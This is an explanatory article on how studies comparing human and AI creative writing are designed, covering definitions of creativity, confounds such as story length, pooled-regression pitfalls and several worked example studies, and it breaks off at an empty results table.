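# Comparing human and AI creative writing: how the studies are designed and what can go wrong

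## What would it mean for a language model to match human creativity in writing?

In comparisons of human and AI creative writing, people and computer programs both write stories, poems or other literary texts, and readers or scoring software judge the results. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many of these experiments since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and their findings conflict. Some of the conflict is real disagreement about how well the programs write, but much of it arises because researchers use "as creative as people" to describe different achievements and because their studies differ in ways that headlines leave out.

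### How a language model writes

The programs are large language models (models, for short), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text, much of the public web included, until it can estimate what is likely to come next after any passage. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The passage that a user supplies is the prompt: "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" is a prompt, and so is a ten-page brief with sample chapters. The program estimates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write this as a product of probabilities. For a text x of three tokens after a prompt z:

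p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | z, x₁) × p(x₃ | z, x₁, x₂)

Longer texts add more terms. Every token depends on the prompt and on everything the program has already produced.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling. In a textbook example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the passage is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a 44 per cent chance of coming next, "the" 33, "your" 15 and "that" 8. Two runs will draw the same word here only about one time in three. Once they draw different words, each continues from a different passage, so the same prompt yields a different story each time.

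Users can change how strongly the model favours likely tokens with a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so "all" rises from 44 to 58 per cent and "that" falls from 8 to 2. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, commercial services do not reliably return the same text twice, which is the subject of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Any one story is therefore a single sample of what the model could write. An experimenter who generates twenty stories and submits the best is testing their own taste as well as the model.

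Experimenters can also use a model as released and steer it only with instructions and examples (a prompted model), or train it further on chosen texts, such as one novelist's books (a fine-tuned model). The two can write very differently.

### Definitions of creativity

Psychologists who define creativity mostly require a creative product to be both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in 2012, and Morris Stein had largely reached it by 1953. Neither condition is enough alone. A random string of letters may be unprecedented, but nobody would praise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) links this point to Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense". Effectiveness is easy to check for a bottle opener, but for a story it might mean that the plot holds together, or that the story makes readers laugh or frightens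 them, so a study has to choose which of these to measure.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, give examples showing that newness and surprise are different. A keyboard with its letters in an untried order is new and may be useful to someone, but it surprises no one because anybody can see that other orders are possible. A joke can be surprising even when little in it is new. Replacing the last word of "To be frank, I'd have to change my personality" with "name" changes only one word, but it makes the reader reinterpret "frank" as a name.

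Yang and Tuzhilin multiply their scores for newness, value and surprise, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. They object to an earlier formula that added the three, because a useful copy could still score fairly well. Researchers who study writing also choose between adding and multiplying, often without stating it. Averaging readers' marks for originality and style is a form of adding, so a polished cliché can score higher than a rough story with a new idea.

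Calling an idea new also requires saying to whom. Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, in which the idea is new to the person who has it, from the rarer historical creativity, in which nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, in *Macbeth*, but the girl is still creative in the psychological sense because she has never read the play. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen the line, so the same sentence from a model looks much more like recall.

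In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly impossible to verify that something is historically new outside a few fields such as mathematics. They instead count a model's response as new when it is far from a reference set of responses to the same prompt. This is measurable, but it is a weaker notion of newness than most readers of fiction have in mind, since a story can differ greatly from what a model usually writes and still closely resemble a published book.

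### The text, and whoever or whatever wrote it

All these definitions concern the finished product. People also call processes and persons creative, and many philosophers think a product is creative only if it came about in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who finds a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative, then learns that wind and waves put the stones there. The arrangement is as pretty as before, but if creativity requires an agent, the walker was wrong to call it creative.

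Philosophers disagree about how a work must be made to count as creative. Some require that the maker did not copy, and others that the maker did not fully plan the result. The condition with the most explicit support is that an agent made the work. Runco argued in 2023 for adding authenticity and intentionality to the standard definition, as the two conditions most useful for telling human from artificial creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that current systems are creative to a degree on what they call the functionalist view, which looks only at outputs. They find that the same systems fall short on the ontological view, which looks at how and why the work came about, because the systems lack intention, motivation of their own, and learning that carries over from one experience to the next. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity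 in Large Language Models*, likewise observe that the verdict on the same model reverses depending on the definition used.

Readers' ratings bear only on the first of these questions. If a novelist spent a month writing a story and a model produced the same story, word for word, in ten seconds, the two copies would on average get the same score in a blind rating, where readers do not know who or what wrote the text. The ratings would therefore contain no information about how the novelist and the model differ, and no statistical analysis of them could recover it.

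Telling readers more does not solve this problem. Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?* describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that AI drove a drawing robot, when they had programmed it to copy an artist's drawings. Participants scored the drawings alone, then with a video of the lines appearing, then with the robot in view as well. The scores rose as participants saw more, although the robot was no more creative. The effect is also inconsistent. Pennanen, Welsch and Guckelsberger (2026), in *Making the Making Visible*, showed people an animation of an AI system producing an image in two experiments with 298 and 295 participants, and creativity ratings did not change on average. Participants who knew little about AI tended to lower their ratings after seeing the process, while those who knew more tended to raise them.

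Some theorists have proposed a version of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence in which a computer is creative if it can pass for a human creator. The usual reply is that a computer could behave as if it were creative without being so. Boden granted, for the sake of argument, that computers cannot really be creative, and asked whether they can at least appear to be. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she wrote that whether computers can really be creative is a philosophical rather than a scientific question, with no clear answer. Rating studies can only address whether computers appear creative, even when their titles suggest more.

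### What "match" can mean

Even the modest claim that a model matched human writers can mean several things, depending on which humans it was compared with. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, recruited 60 fluent English speakers in the UK through a crowd-work website, with secondary schooling as the educational requirement. A model that equals their average writes about as well as a typical adult. Trained writers set a much higher standard, and leading novelists a higher one still, so a model can match the crowd workers and still write far worse than a leading novelist.

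The most creative human writing may also differ from the rest in kind. Boden distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing style allows, and changing the style so that it allows ideas it didn't before. A few novelists do the third. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that models manage only the first two, but they reason from how models sample text, not from a test, and they concede that testing for the third may be impossible. A rating of one short story gives little evidence of whether a writer can change a style.

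A claim that a model matches human creativity can cover a single text or many. Albalak and colleagues call a single response creative when it is both good and far from the reference set. They call a system creative when it reliably produces such responses and the responses also differ from one another. A model that writes a fine story about a lighthouse keeper, then gives the next fifty users the same story with the names changed, meets the first standard but not the second. To measure the second, they drew 64 responses to each prompt and counted those that were novel, good and distinct. Their best method, applied to a small open model, averaged 22.8 such responses per prompt.

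Finally, preferring a text is different from mistaking it for human work. A reader may enjoy a story while being quite sure that a machine wrote it, and a clumsy story may pass as human because it is clumsy. Ismayilzada and colleagues sensibly asked for creativity ratings and for a human-or-AI guess as separate questions. A third possible outcome is a tie in the ratings, which is hard to interpret. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, blind readers gave 100 human stories from an online writing forum an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity, and 100 model stories 3.27. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, because a small study whose raters disagree will often miss a real one.

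### From bricks to stories

Early studies mostly avoided these difficulties by leaving stories out. Researchers gave models psychologists' tests for people, especially J. P. Guilford's Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Models from before 2025 already came close to human scores. But according to *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), tests designed for people often have poor external validity for models, meaning that a good score does not predict much outside the test. Tutone and colleagues add that the link between such tests and creativity remains unproven even for humans.

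Listing uses for a brick exercises originality but not the ability to refine, test and evaluate ideas. Each use can be stated in a few words and doesn't have to fit with anything else. In a story, the writer has to discard most of their ideas, keep the voice consistent, and make a surprise at the end fit what the beginning set up. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) argues similarly that high-level creativity in the arts and sciences takes refinement, testing and evaluation as well as originality.

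### The six parts of a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes ghost stories as well as the members of an evening class. The writers are the class members and the model. The task is the brief they receive, including its time limit and any rules about length. The texts are the stories that readers see, which may differ from what the writers handed in if someone has corrected the spelling or removed the failures. The raters may be classmates, editors, strangers on the internet or another model. The measure is how they judge the stories, such as by giving each a mark out of five or picking the better of two. The analysis turns a few hundred of these judgments into one finding. Changing any of these parts can change the answer, even if the model stays the same.

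Comparisons most often go wrong because of a confound, which is a difference between the two groups, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Suppose someone buys one coffee from the café next door and another from a café across town, carries both home and asks a friend which is better. The friend prefers the one from next door, but we can't tell whether that is because it is better coffee or because it is hotter. Asking a hundred friends would not help, because the coffee from across town would be lukewarm for all of them.

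In the ghost-story contest, the members write after work and stop at 300 words, while the model writes 500. If readers like the model's stories better, they may be responding to the ghosts or to the extra detail. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that the creativity ratings of lay readers, people with no training in writing or literature, rose with features such as the number of words. Spelling mistakes can also bias the comparison, as can a layout that reveals which stories the model wrote. The researcher could cut the model's stories to 300 words, but then readers would be judging edited stories whose endings the model did not choose.

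## What does one complete comparison look like?

The 2024 study by Ismayilzada and colleagues is a useful worked example because it is small enough to follow in full, from the instructions to the statistics, and because its three panels of judges disagreed sharply about the same stories. All its models predate 2025, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still face the same design choices.

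### The stories

Each writer received three words and had to use them in a creative story of at most five sentences. The researchers took four sets of words from earlier psychological research on human creativity. The words are closely related in two sets (stamp, letter, send; petrol, diesel, pump) but not in the other two (gloom, payment, exist; organ, empire, comply). The instructions also ruled out the most obvious story, so writers given stamp, letter and send could not simply have someone stamp a letter and send it. People and models received the same wording.

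Sixty people and 60 models each wrote one story for each set, for a total of 480 stories. The models ranged from leading commercial systems of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to very small ones, and included one built for programming. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.7.

In *Let Me Tell You a Story*, Orwig and Schacter describe an earlier experiment with almost the same task, which they and two colleagues published in 2024. They sampled GPT-3 and GPT-4 repeatedly, counted each run as a separate writer, and found no difference in creative quality between the models' stories and people's. The two results can both be right because repeated runs show how one model's stories vary, while single stories from 60 models show how a whole generation of models, including weak ones, compares with a crowd of people.

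Before anyone judged the stories, Ismayilzada and colleagues removed those with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, to keep the rest meaningful and comparable in length. That left 431 stories, 208 by people and 223 by models. The instructions set a limit of five sentences, but the filter removed two-sentence stories, which obeyed the limit, and kept seven-sentence stories, which broke it. People lost 32 of their 240 stories and models lost 17 of 240, though up to four of the 32 were by a participant whom the researchers excluded for ignoring the instructions. These totals don't show whether the missing stories were good or bad, but a filter that removes more stories from one side can shift that side's average.

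### The judges

The first panel consisted of two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, who worked as research assistants and whom Ismayilzada and colleagues call experts. They scored all 431 stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They knew nothing about the study's design, and the stories had no author labels.

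The second panel was 96 lay readers recruited from the same crowd-work site as the human writers. To save time and money, the researchers gave them only 273 of the stories, with five readers per story. For the third panel, they prompted Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 to answer the same questions about all 431 stories. Models used this way are called LLM judges.

The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure how closely the members of each panel agreed. It is close to 1 when raters give the same story the same score and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 for the students, depending on the question, and from 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay readers. The LLM judges reached 0.86 to 0.94 on the four quality scores, but only 0.43 on who had written the story. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, and the three LLM judges may share errors because their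 developers use similar methods and training text.

The four quality scores were also highly correlated, at 0.83 to 0.89 among the students and 0.92 to 0.99 among the LLM judges. Judges who found a story more surprising, for example, also tended to find it more effective. The researchers therefore analysed only the creativity scores and the guesses about authorship.

### Opposite verdicts

The average creativity scores, out of five, were as follows.

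| Judges | Human stories | Model stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graduate students | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The students rated human stories 1.25 points higher than model stories, a large gap given that their scores for model stories typically differed from the average by only about half a point. Lay readers rated the model stories higher by almost the same margin, and the LLM judges rated them higher by 1.85 points.

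Lay readers gave the model stories higher scores even though they identified the author correctly 81 per cent of the time. When asked how they had told the two apart, they described human stories as simple, short and personal, with spelling and grammar errors. They called model stories wordy and formulaic, and some found them hard to read. Oddly, the same readers rated the model stories as more creative. They may have used "creative" to mean elaborate or fanciful, whether or not they enjoyed the story.

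Another problem is that the students guessed correctly 94 per cent of the time, so they in effect knew who had written almost every story, even without labels. They also knew from the question that some of the authors were AI. If they disliked machine writing on principle, that could have lowered the scores they gave the AI stories, and the design can't separate such a dislike from an honest judgment of the prose.

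The LLM judges may have had the opposite bias. Models from the same three families wrote some of the stories, and Ismayilzada and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges favour their own output.

### Why did the students and the lay readers disagree?

Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute the split mainly to expertise. They suggest that complicated language seems creative to untrained readers, while trained readers notice whether the story itself is surprising. That may be true, but the two panels also differed in ways other than training.

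One difference between the students and the lay readers is how much they read. Each student read all 431 stories, while the 96 lay readers did 1,365 readings in total, or about 14 each. The models often repeated phrases. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories and "in the heart of a" another 20 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Someone who reads 14 stories may never notice the repetition, but someone who reads all 223 model stories would almost certainly notice it and probably start to mark it down. Lay readers might have agreed with the students if they had read all the stories.

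Another difference is that the expert panel had only two members. Their 431 pairs of scores measure these two students' taste quite precisely, but give little evidence about whether other students would share it, let alone novelists or fiction editors. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that professional writers might have made the panel more reliable, but they also cite research in which partly trained raters were as reliable as experts, and sometimes more so. But reliability here means consistency, and two consistent students could still value different things than an editor would.

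Length is a confound here, as in the ghost-story contest. The researchers limited the number of sentences but not words, and the models wrote longer sentences and longer stories, with more distinct words. This could explain much of the lay readers' and LLM judges' preferences. The students favoured the shorter stories, so length could explain their preference only if they disliked it. A word limit or a statistical correction for length would have reduced the problem, although both have drawbacks.

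### What the scores followed

To help explain each panel's scores, Ismayilzada and colleagues computed six text metrics for every story, which are numbers a program calculates from the words by a fixed formula. Semantic diversity was the average distance in meaning between a story and the others written from the same three words. Lexical diversity was the share of a story's words and phrases that do not repeat within it. Novelty compared the distance in meaning between a story's main words with the same figure for all the stories. Surprise measured how much a story shifts from one sentence to the next. The last two metrics measured complexity, one by the depth of the sentences' grammatical structure and the other by the number of different words.

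The researchers then ran a regression for each panel. A regression finds the metric weights that come closest to reproducing the scores. A positive weight means that scores rise with the metric when the other metrics stay the same, and a negative weight means that they fall.

The students' scores rose mainly with semantic diversity (weight 0.56) and slightly with surprise and lexical diversity (0.09 each). The lay readers' scores rose with the number of different words (0.37) and fell as semantic diversity (−0.32) and novelty (−0.20) increased. The LLM judges' scores showed the same pattern as the lay readers' scores, but more strongly, with weights of 0.42, −0.58 and −0.21 for the same three metrics.

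Taken at face value, these weights mean that the students gave higher scores to unusual stories, while the lay readers and LLM judges gave higher scores to stories with a large vocabulary and lower scores to unusual ones. Ismayilzada and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion. But it is unclear why lay readers, whose instructions defined creativity and novelty, would penalise a story for being unlike the rest.

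### The trouble with pooling

There is a simpler explanation. Each regression pooled human and model stories without a term for whether a person or a model wrote them. Any feature that differs between the two groups can therefore seem to explain why a panel preferred one group, even if something else caused the preference. Suppose three people and three models write one story each, and a reader scores them as in this invented example.

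| Story | Written by | Different words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person | 30 | 3.0 |
| B | Person | 40 | 2.5 |
| C | Person | 50 | 2.0 |
| D | Model | 70 | 4.5 |
| E | Model | 80 | 4.0 |
| F | Model | 90 | 3.5 |

In a regression on all six stories, every ten extra words add a quarter of a point to the score. Among the three human stories, however, every ten extra words lower the score by half a point, and the same is true among the three model stories. This reader dislikes long-winded writing but likes something else about the model stories, perhaps their correct spelling. Since the model stories also happen to be longer, that preference appears in the regression as an effect of length.

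Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with a medicine. Higher doses go with better recovery across all patients, but with worse recovery among men alone and among women alone. A doctor who looked only at the combined figures would raise the dose and make recovery worse for both groups.

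Complete reversals are fairly rare. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which they appeared in 1.67 per cent of randomly generated tables. But a pooled regression can mislead even without a complete reversal. If vocabulary made no difference within either group in the example, so that every human story scored 2.5 and every model story scored 4, the regression would still show scores rising with the number of different words.

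Ismayilzada and colleagues' weights look much like what we would expect if this had happened. The second column below is each panel's average for human stories minus its average for model stories.

| Judges | Human score minus model score | Weight of semantic diversity | Weight of different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graduate students | +1.25 | +0.56 | +0.03 |
| 96 lay readers | −1.20 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
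| Three LLM judges | −1.85 | −0.58 | +0.42 |

The models tended to write alike, so a model story resembled many others in the set and a human story resembled few. Human stories therefore scored higher on semantic diversity. This metric's weight would then tend to be positive for any panel that preferred the human stories, for whatever reason, and negative for any panel that preferred the model stories. The table shows this pattern, and the panel with the widest gap in favour of the models has the most negative weight.

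The number of different words fits less well. The students preferred the human stories, which had fewer different words, so this metric should have a negative weight, but its weight is about zero. That is not decisive, because when two metrics both separate the groups, a regression can attribute most of the difference to one of them. The students may really have valued unusual stories. The researchers could test this with the data they already have by checking whether the students gave higher scores to the more unusual stories among the human stories alone, and then among the model stories alone.

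Tutone and colleagues ran this kind of check on an LLM judge. They compared its scores with readers' scores on human-written stories only. Had they included model stories, the judge and the readers might have seemed to agree merely because both liked one group better. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For creativity it was 0.23, which means that, leaving ties aside, the judge and the readers put about 61 of every 100 pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance. For surprise it was 0.01, which is no better than chance.

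### Letting the weights differ

Researchers can also keep all the texts in one regression and tell it who wrote each of them. Yang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, did this with Chinese-language essays by eighth-graders and by GPT-5. Their model was:

score = β₀ + β₁ × author + Σ βᵢ × featureᵢ + Σ γᵢ × (author × featureᵢ) + error

Here "author" is 0 for a person and 1 for GPT-5, and the features are 15 text metrics. For a human essay, every term that contains "author" is zero, so βᵢ is the weight of feature i among human essays. For a GPT-5 essay, the weight is βᵢ + γᵢ. When γᵢ is clearly different from zero, feature i relates to the scores differently in the two groups, and a single pooled weight would be wrong for at least one of them.

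Yang and colleagues found several such features. In the pupils' essays, a more varied vocabulary went with higher originality scores, but in GPT-5's essays the link disappeared or reversed. Pooling still affected an earlier step of their analysis. They started with more than 50 candidate features and kept the 15 that correlated with the scores across human and model texts combined. This step could have excluded a feature that went with higher scores in human essays and lower scores in model essays, because the opposite correlations could have cancelled out.

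Their scores also differ from the 2024 ones. Ismayilzada and colleagues' two students gave human stories 3.87 for effectiveness and model stories 2.17, a wider gap than for creativity. In the newer study, five trained graduate students rated GPT-5 as more effective than the human writers on all four tasks. They rated people as more original on only one task, speculative fiction about work in 2040, for which the unaided human group was 25 undergraduates. That advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added a third group, students who had written with help from the much older GPT-2.

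Better models are one likely reason for the change, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from their scores how much of it is due to the models. The human writers in three of the four newer tasks were about fourteen years old, while the adults in the 2024 study were 39 on average. The newer texts were also in another language and much longer, with a minimum of 400 Chinese characters for the school essays, and the five graduate students had trained together on a shared scoring guide beforehand.

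## How is the writing task made the same for people and models?

To compare people and models fairly, researchers have to give both the same task, but they differ over how much of the story to supply. If everyone writes whatever they like, one writer may produce a story about a divorce and another a story about a dragon, and the result will depend on which subject readers prefer. A detailed outline removes that problem, but then the researcher has done much of the inventing. Researchers have supplied a plot, a title, a very odd premise, or the first half of a story. The four main experiments all used models from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still use their designs in newer studies.

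### A plot taken from a published story

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, started with 12 short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 2020 and 2023, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each story in one sentence, and the researchers checked the summaries. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 to each write a "New Yorker-style story" from every summary, about as long as the original. This gave them 48 stories in 12 groups of four, each group sharing a plot. They supplied the plots because earlier research had found models poor at inventing them, and because a shared plot would let readers judge the writing separately from the idea behind it.

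Chakrabarty and colleagues based their scoring guide on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from the 1960s. The tests score answers for fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality, and elaboration (how much detail). A finished story isn't a list of ideas, so they asked eight writers and writing teachers what each quality would mean in fiction, and condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes/no questions. Some of the meanings changed in the process. For example, fluency, which is a count in Torrance's tests, came to cover pacing and endings.

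Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with master's degrees, then answered the questions without knowing who had written each story. Three experts read each group, so every percentage in the table is based on 36 answers.

| Question, in short | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fluency* | | | | |
| Do the parts form a unified whole? | 92% | 56% | 33% | 22% |
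| Does time speed up and slow down fittingly? | 94% | 61% | 53% | 8% |
| Do scenes and summary balance? | 92% | 58% | 50% | 8% |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89% | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| *Flexibility* | | | | |
| Do inner life and outward action balance? | 92% | 36% | 19% | 17% |
| Are different viewpoints convincing, even unlikeable ones? | 72% | 19% | 17% | 8% |
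| Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| *Originality* | | | | |
| Would an average reader take away an original idea? | 75% | 11% | 19% | 0% |
| Is it free of clichés? | 92% | 19% | 44% | 3% |
| Is the form original? | 64% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| *Elaboration* | | | | |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94% | 58% | 42% | 17% |
| Is each character as complex as the story needs? | 61% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
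| Is there meaning below the surface? | 89% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
| **Average** | **85%** | **30%** | **28%** | **9%** |

The models' stories came closest to the human ones on pacing and scene-setting, and were furthest behind on subtext. When the experts ranked the four stories in a group, they put the human one first in 32 of 36 rankings.

The questions favour "highbrow" literary fiction, a bias that Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. The eight people who proposed the questions revised their suggestions after reading a sample story from *The New Yorker*, and one of the ten judges remarked that some excellent stories failed the questions about viewpoint and form. The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, although their totals agreed well. Later researchers have trimmed the list. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the same 12 plots, keeps only the six of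 the 14 questions on which the experts reached at least moderate agreement. *CLIN* (2026), a scoring method for short Persian literary texts, drops flexibility because earlier studies had found that it closely tracks fluency.

A bigger worry is that some of the one-sentence plots GPT-4 wrote to summarize the original stories are vague. Some are concrete, like the one in which a new mother leaves hospital with a baby she knows isn't hers. But the summary of "Listening for the Click" ends with "a journey of introspection, betrayal, love, and personal growth". A model given this sentence is more or less being asked for a cliché, and will lose marks for writing one. The original writer never worked from that sentence. The magazine's editors had also picked these 12 stories from everything available to them, while each model's first attempt went to the judges once it was long enough. On the other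 hand, the models were given plots that came from very good writers.

Newer studies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *StoryScope* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to work out a premise for each of 10,272 human stories, then gave the premises to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) uses much shorter premises. A model reduces each prize-winning piece of flash fiction to fewer than 20 words, with no names and nothing about style. This leaves the writing model freer, but the wording can still steer it. One premise is "a parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", which would be hard to write from without becoming sentimental.

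*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a November re-examination of the *StoryScope* data, notes that a comparison under the same conditions needs people to write new stories from the same prompts, and that the dataset has no such stories. Where researchers have commissioned the human texts, experts have still preferred them, at least against models that were only prompted. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and models to imitate the same authors. Experts chose the human text 82.7 per cent of the time, but once the models had been fine-tuned on the authors' books, they chose the AI text 62 per cent of the time.

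### Sixty film titles

Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024), in *Pron vs Prompt*, called the New Yorker design asymmetrical because expanding a summary is only one part of creative writing. They gave both writers only a title for each text. The human writer was Patricio Pron, an Argentine novelist whom the magazine *Granta* had listed among the best young writers in Spanish. Pron and GPT-4 each thought up 30 titles for imaginary films, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for all 60. GPT-4 wrote its synopses in both Spanish and English, for a total of 180 texts. Six critics and scholars of literature or translation each rated 120 texts from 0 to 3 for attractiveness, originality and creativity. They also judged whether each text belonged in an anthology and whether its author had a recognisable voice.

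Pron's synopses averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, while GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times, but no two critics gave it to the same text.

Because Pron and GPT-4 each wrote for both sets of titles, the researchers could also measure how much the titles mattered. Pron's included "Mental illness three days a week" and "The Lego woman". GPT-4's included "Echoes of a lost dream", "Echoes of the future", "The mosaic of time" and "The shadows of time". GPT-4 scored 57 per cent higher for originality of style and 45 per cent higher for belonging in an anthology when it wrote for Pron's titles than when it wrote for its own. Its creativity score was also higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

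Pron did, if anything, slightly better with GPT-4's titles than with his own. He told the researchers that he hadn't liked GPT-4's titles at all and had "tried to take them in completely different directions". His best-rated synopsis was for one of them, "Fragments of an invisible yesterday", which he turned into a satire in which Walt Disney's heirs thaw him out to run the company. GPT-4's best-rated synopses, in English and in Spanish, were both for Pron's titles.

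Even a title of a few words can help one side. GPT-4 would have looked better if Pron had supplied all 60 titles, and worse if it had supplied them all itself. Taking half from each is sensible, but it doesn't show why the titles made a difference. The critics read each synopsis with its title, and a witty title may have put them in a better mood even if GPT-4 wrote no better.

The Spanish texts raise a separate problem, because models learn from far more English than any other language. Three of the critics compared Pron's Spanish with GPT-4's Spanish, and the other three, who were bilingual, compared it with GPT-4's English. GPT-4 trailed Pron on having a recognisable voice by 1.54 points in Spanish and 0.80 in English. The gap was also clearly smaller in English for style, creativity and anthology potential, but not for the attractiveness or originality of the theme. This pattern would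 be expected if the weakness lay in GPT-4's Spanish and not in its ideas. But the panels also differed in background, since the Spanish panel taught literature or writing and the bilingual panel came mostly from translation. Comparing each panel's scores for GPT-4 with its scores for Pron corrects for a panel that marks everyone harshly, but not for one that particularly likes Pron.

Translation can put every story in one language, but it creates a new difference between the human and AI stories. Tutone and colleagues offered their stories in Italian as well as English. Each model translated its own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading Gemini's wording.

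### A duel with a pterodactyl

In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked people and models to write the same scene in the style of the American novelist John Kennedy Toole. It was an epic account of single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. The researchers wanted a scene that nobody had written before, so that models couldn't adapt an existing story, and they kept the idea off the internet until the models had answered.

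Twelve models wrote five stories each, and five creative writing students wrote one each. Ten other raters, also creative writing students, each marked 13 stories, one from each model and one by a person, so a harsh marker affected the models and the human group equally. The rubric had ten items worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored highest, with 80.2 out of 100, followed by Claude 1.2 with 74.4 and the human writers with 70.1. The other ten models scored between 32.1 and 69.5. With only ten ratings for each model and ten for the students as a group, the test on overall scores found no significant difference between the students and any of the top six models.

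This design controls the task better than a summary of a published story does, because people and models answered the same request and neither had seen an answer to it. But the rubric rewarded following that request closely. Five of its items covered general craft, and the other five covered the brief, such as Toole's style, dark humour and the fight itself. The students finished 10.1 points behind GPT-4, and more than half of that gap came from two items: handling of the epic genre, where they scored 4.9 against GPT-4's 8.1, and the combat, where they scored 6.3 against 8.5. They scored highest of all on creativity and originality, with 8.0 against GPT-4's 7.6. A student who decided that an undignified scuffle would suit Ignatius Reilly better than an epic duel might have written a funnier story and lost marks for it.

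It's also hard to generalise from a single premise, or to guess which side this one suited. The students could study Toole's style before they started, and some of the models had probably been trained on the novel, or at least on a lot of writing about it. Raters may also have recognised some of the writers. The acknowledgements list ten volunteers for "the writing and grading", but the study had five writers and ten raters, so some of the writers probably also graded. Any who were given their own story would have recognised it.

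Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams listed six differences between their study and the New Yorker one, including story length, rubric and the number of prompts. They thought the two most important were that the *New Yorker* writers were much more accomplished than the students in their own study, and that those writers had worked without constraints while the models had to adapt to someone else's plot. That is plausible, but the two differences occurred together, so we can't tell from these studies how much each contributed.

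Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) later combined the data from all three studies in *The Reader is the Metric*. Readers preferred the AI text 2 per cent of the time for the New Yorker stories, 13 per cent for the Pron contest and 23 per cent for the pterodactyl. The pterodactyl figure is low even though GPT-4 won that contest, because it covers all 12 models, including the weak ones. The three authors explain the disagreement between studies mainly by the readers' tastes, but their data can't rule out the tasks as a cause, because the studies differed in both task and readers.

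### The same first half

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, held more of the story constant than anyone else. They took 25 openings in Japanese, each 300 to 500 syllables long, by professional and amateur authors. Each opening had four continuations: the author's own, one that ChatGPT-4 wrote with no guidance beyond the opening, one that it wrote from a detailed prompt (which told it, for example, to write as an experienced novelist), and one that it wrote with a human author, who chose, edited and rewrote. Fifty-eight people with backgrounds in literature or writing ranked the four continuations of every story in the summer of 2024, without knowing which was which.

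First place earned 10 points, second 7, third 4 and fourth 1. Over 25 stories, a continuation type that readers ranked no better or worse than the others would total 137.5 points per reader. The average totals were as follows.

| Second half | Average total per reader |
|---|---|
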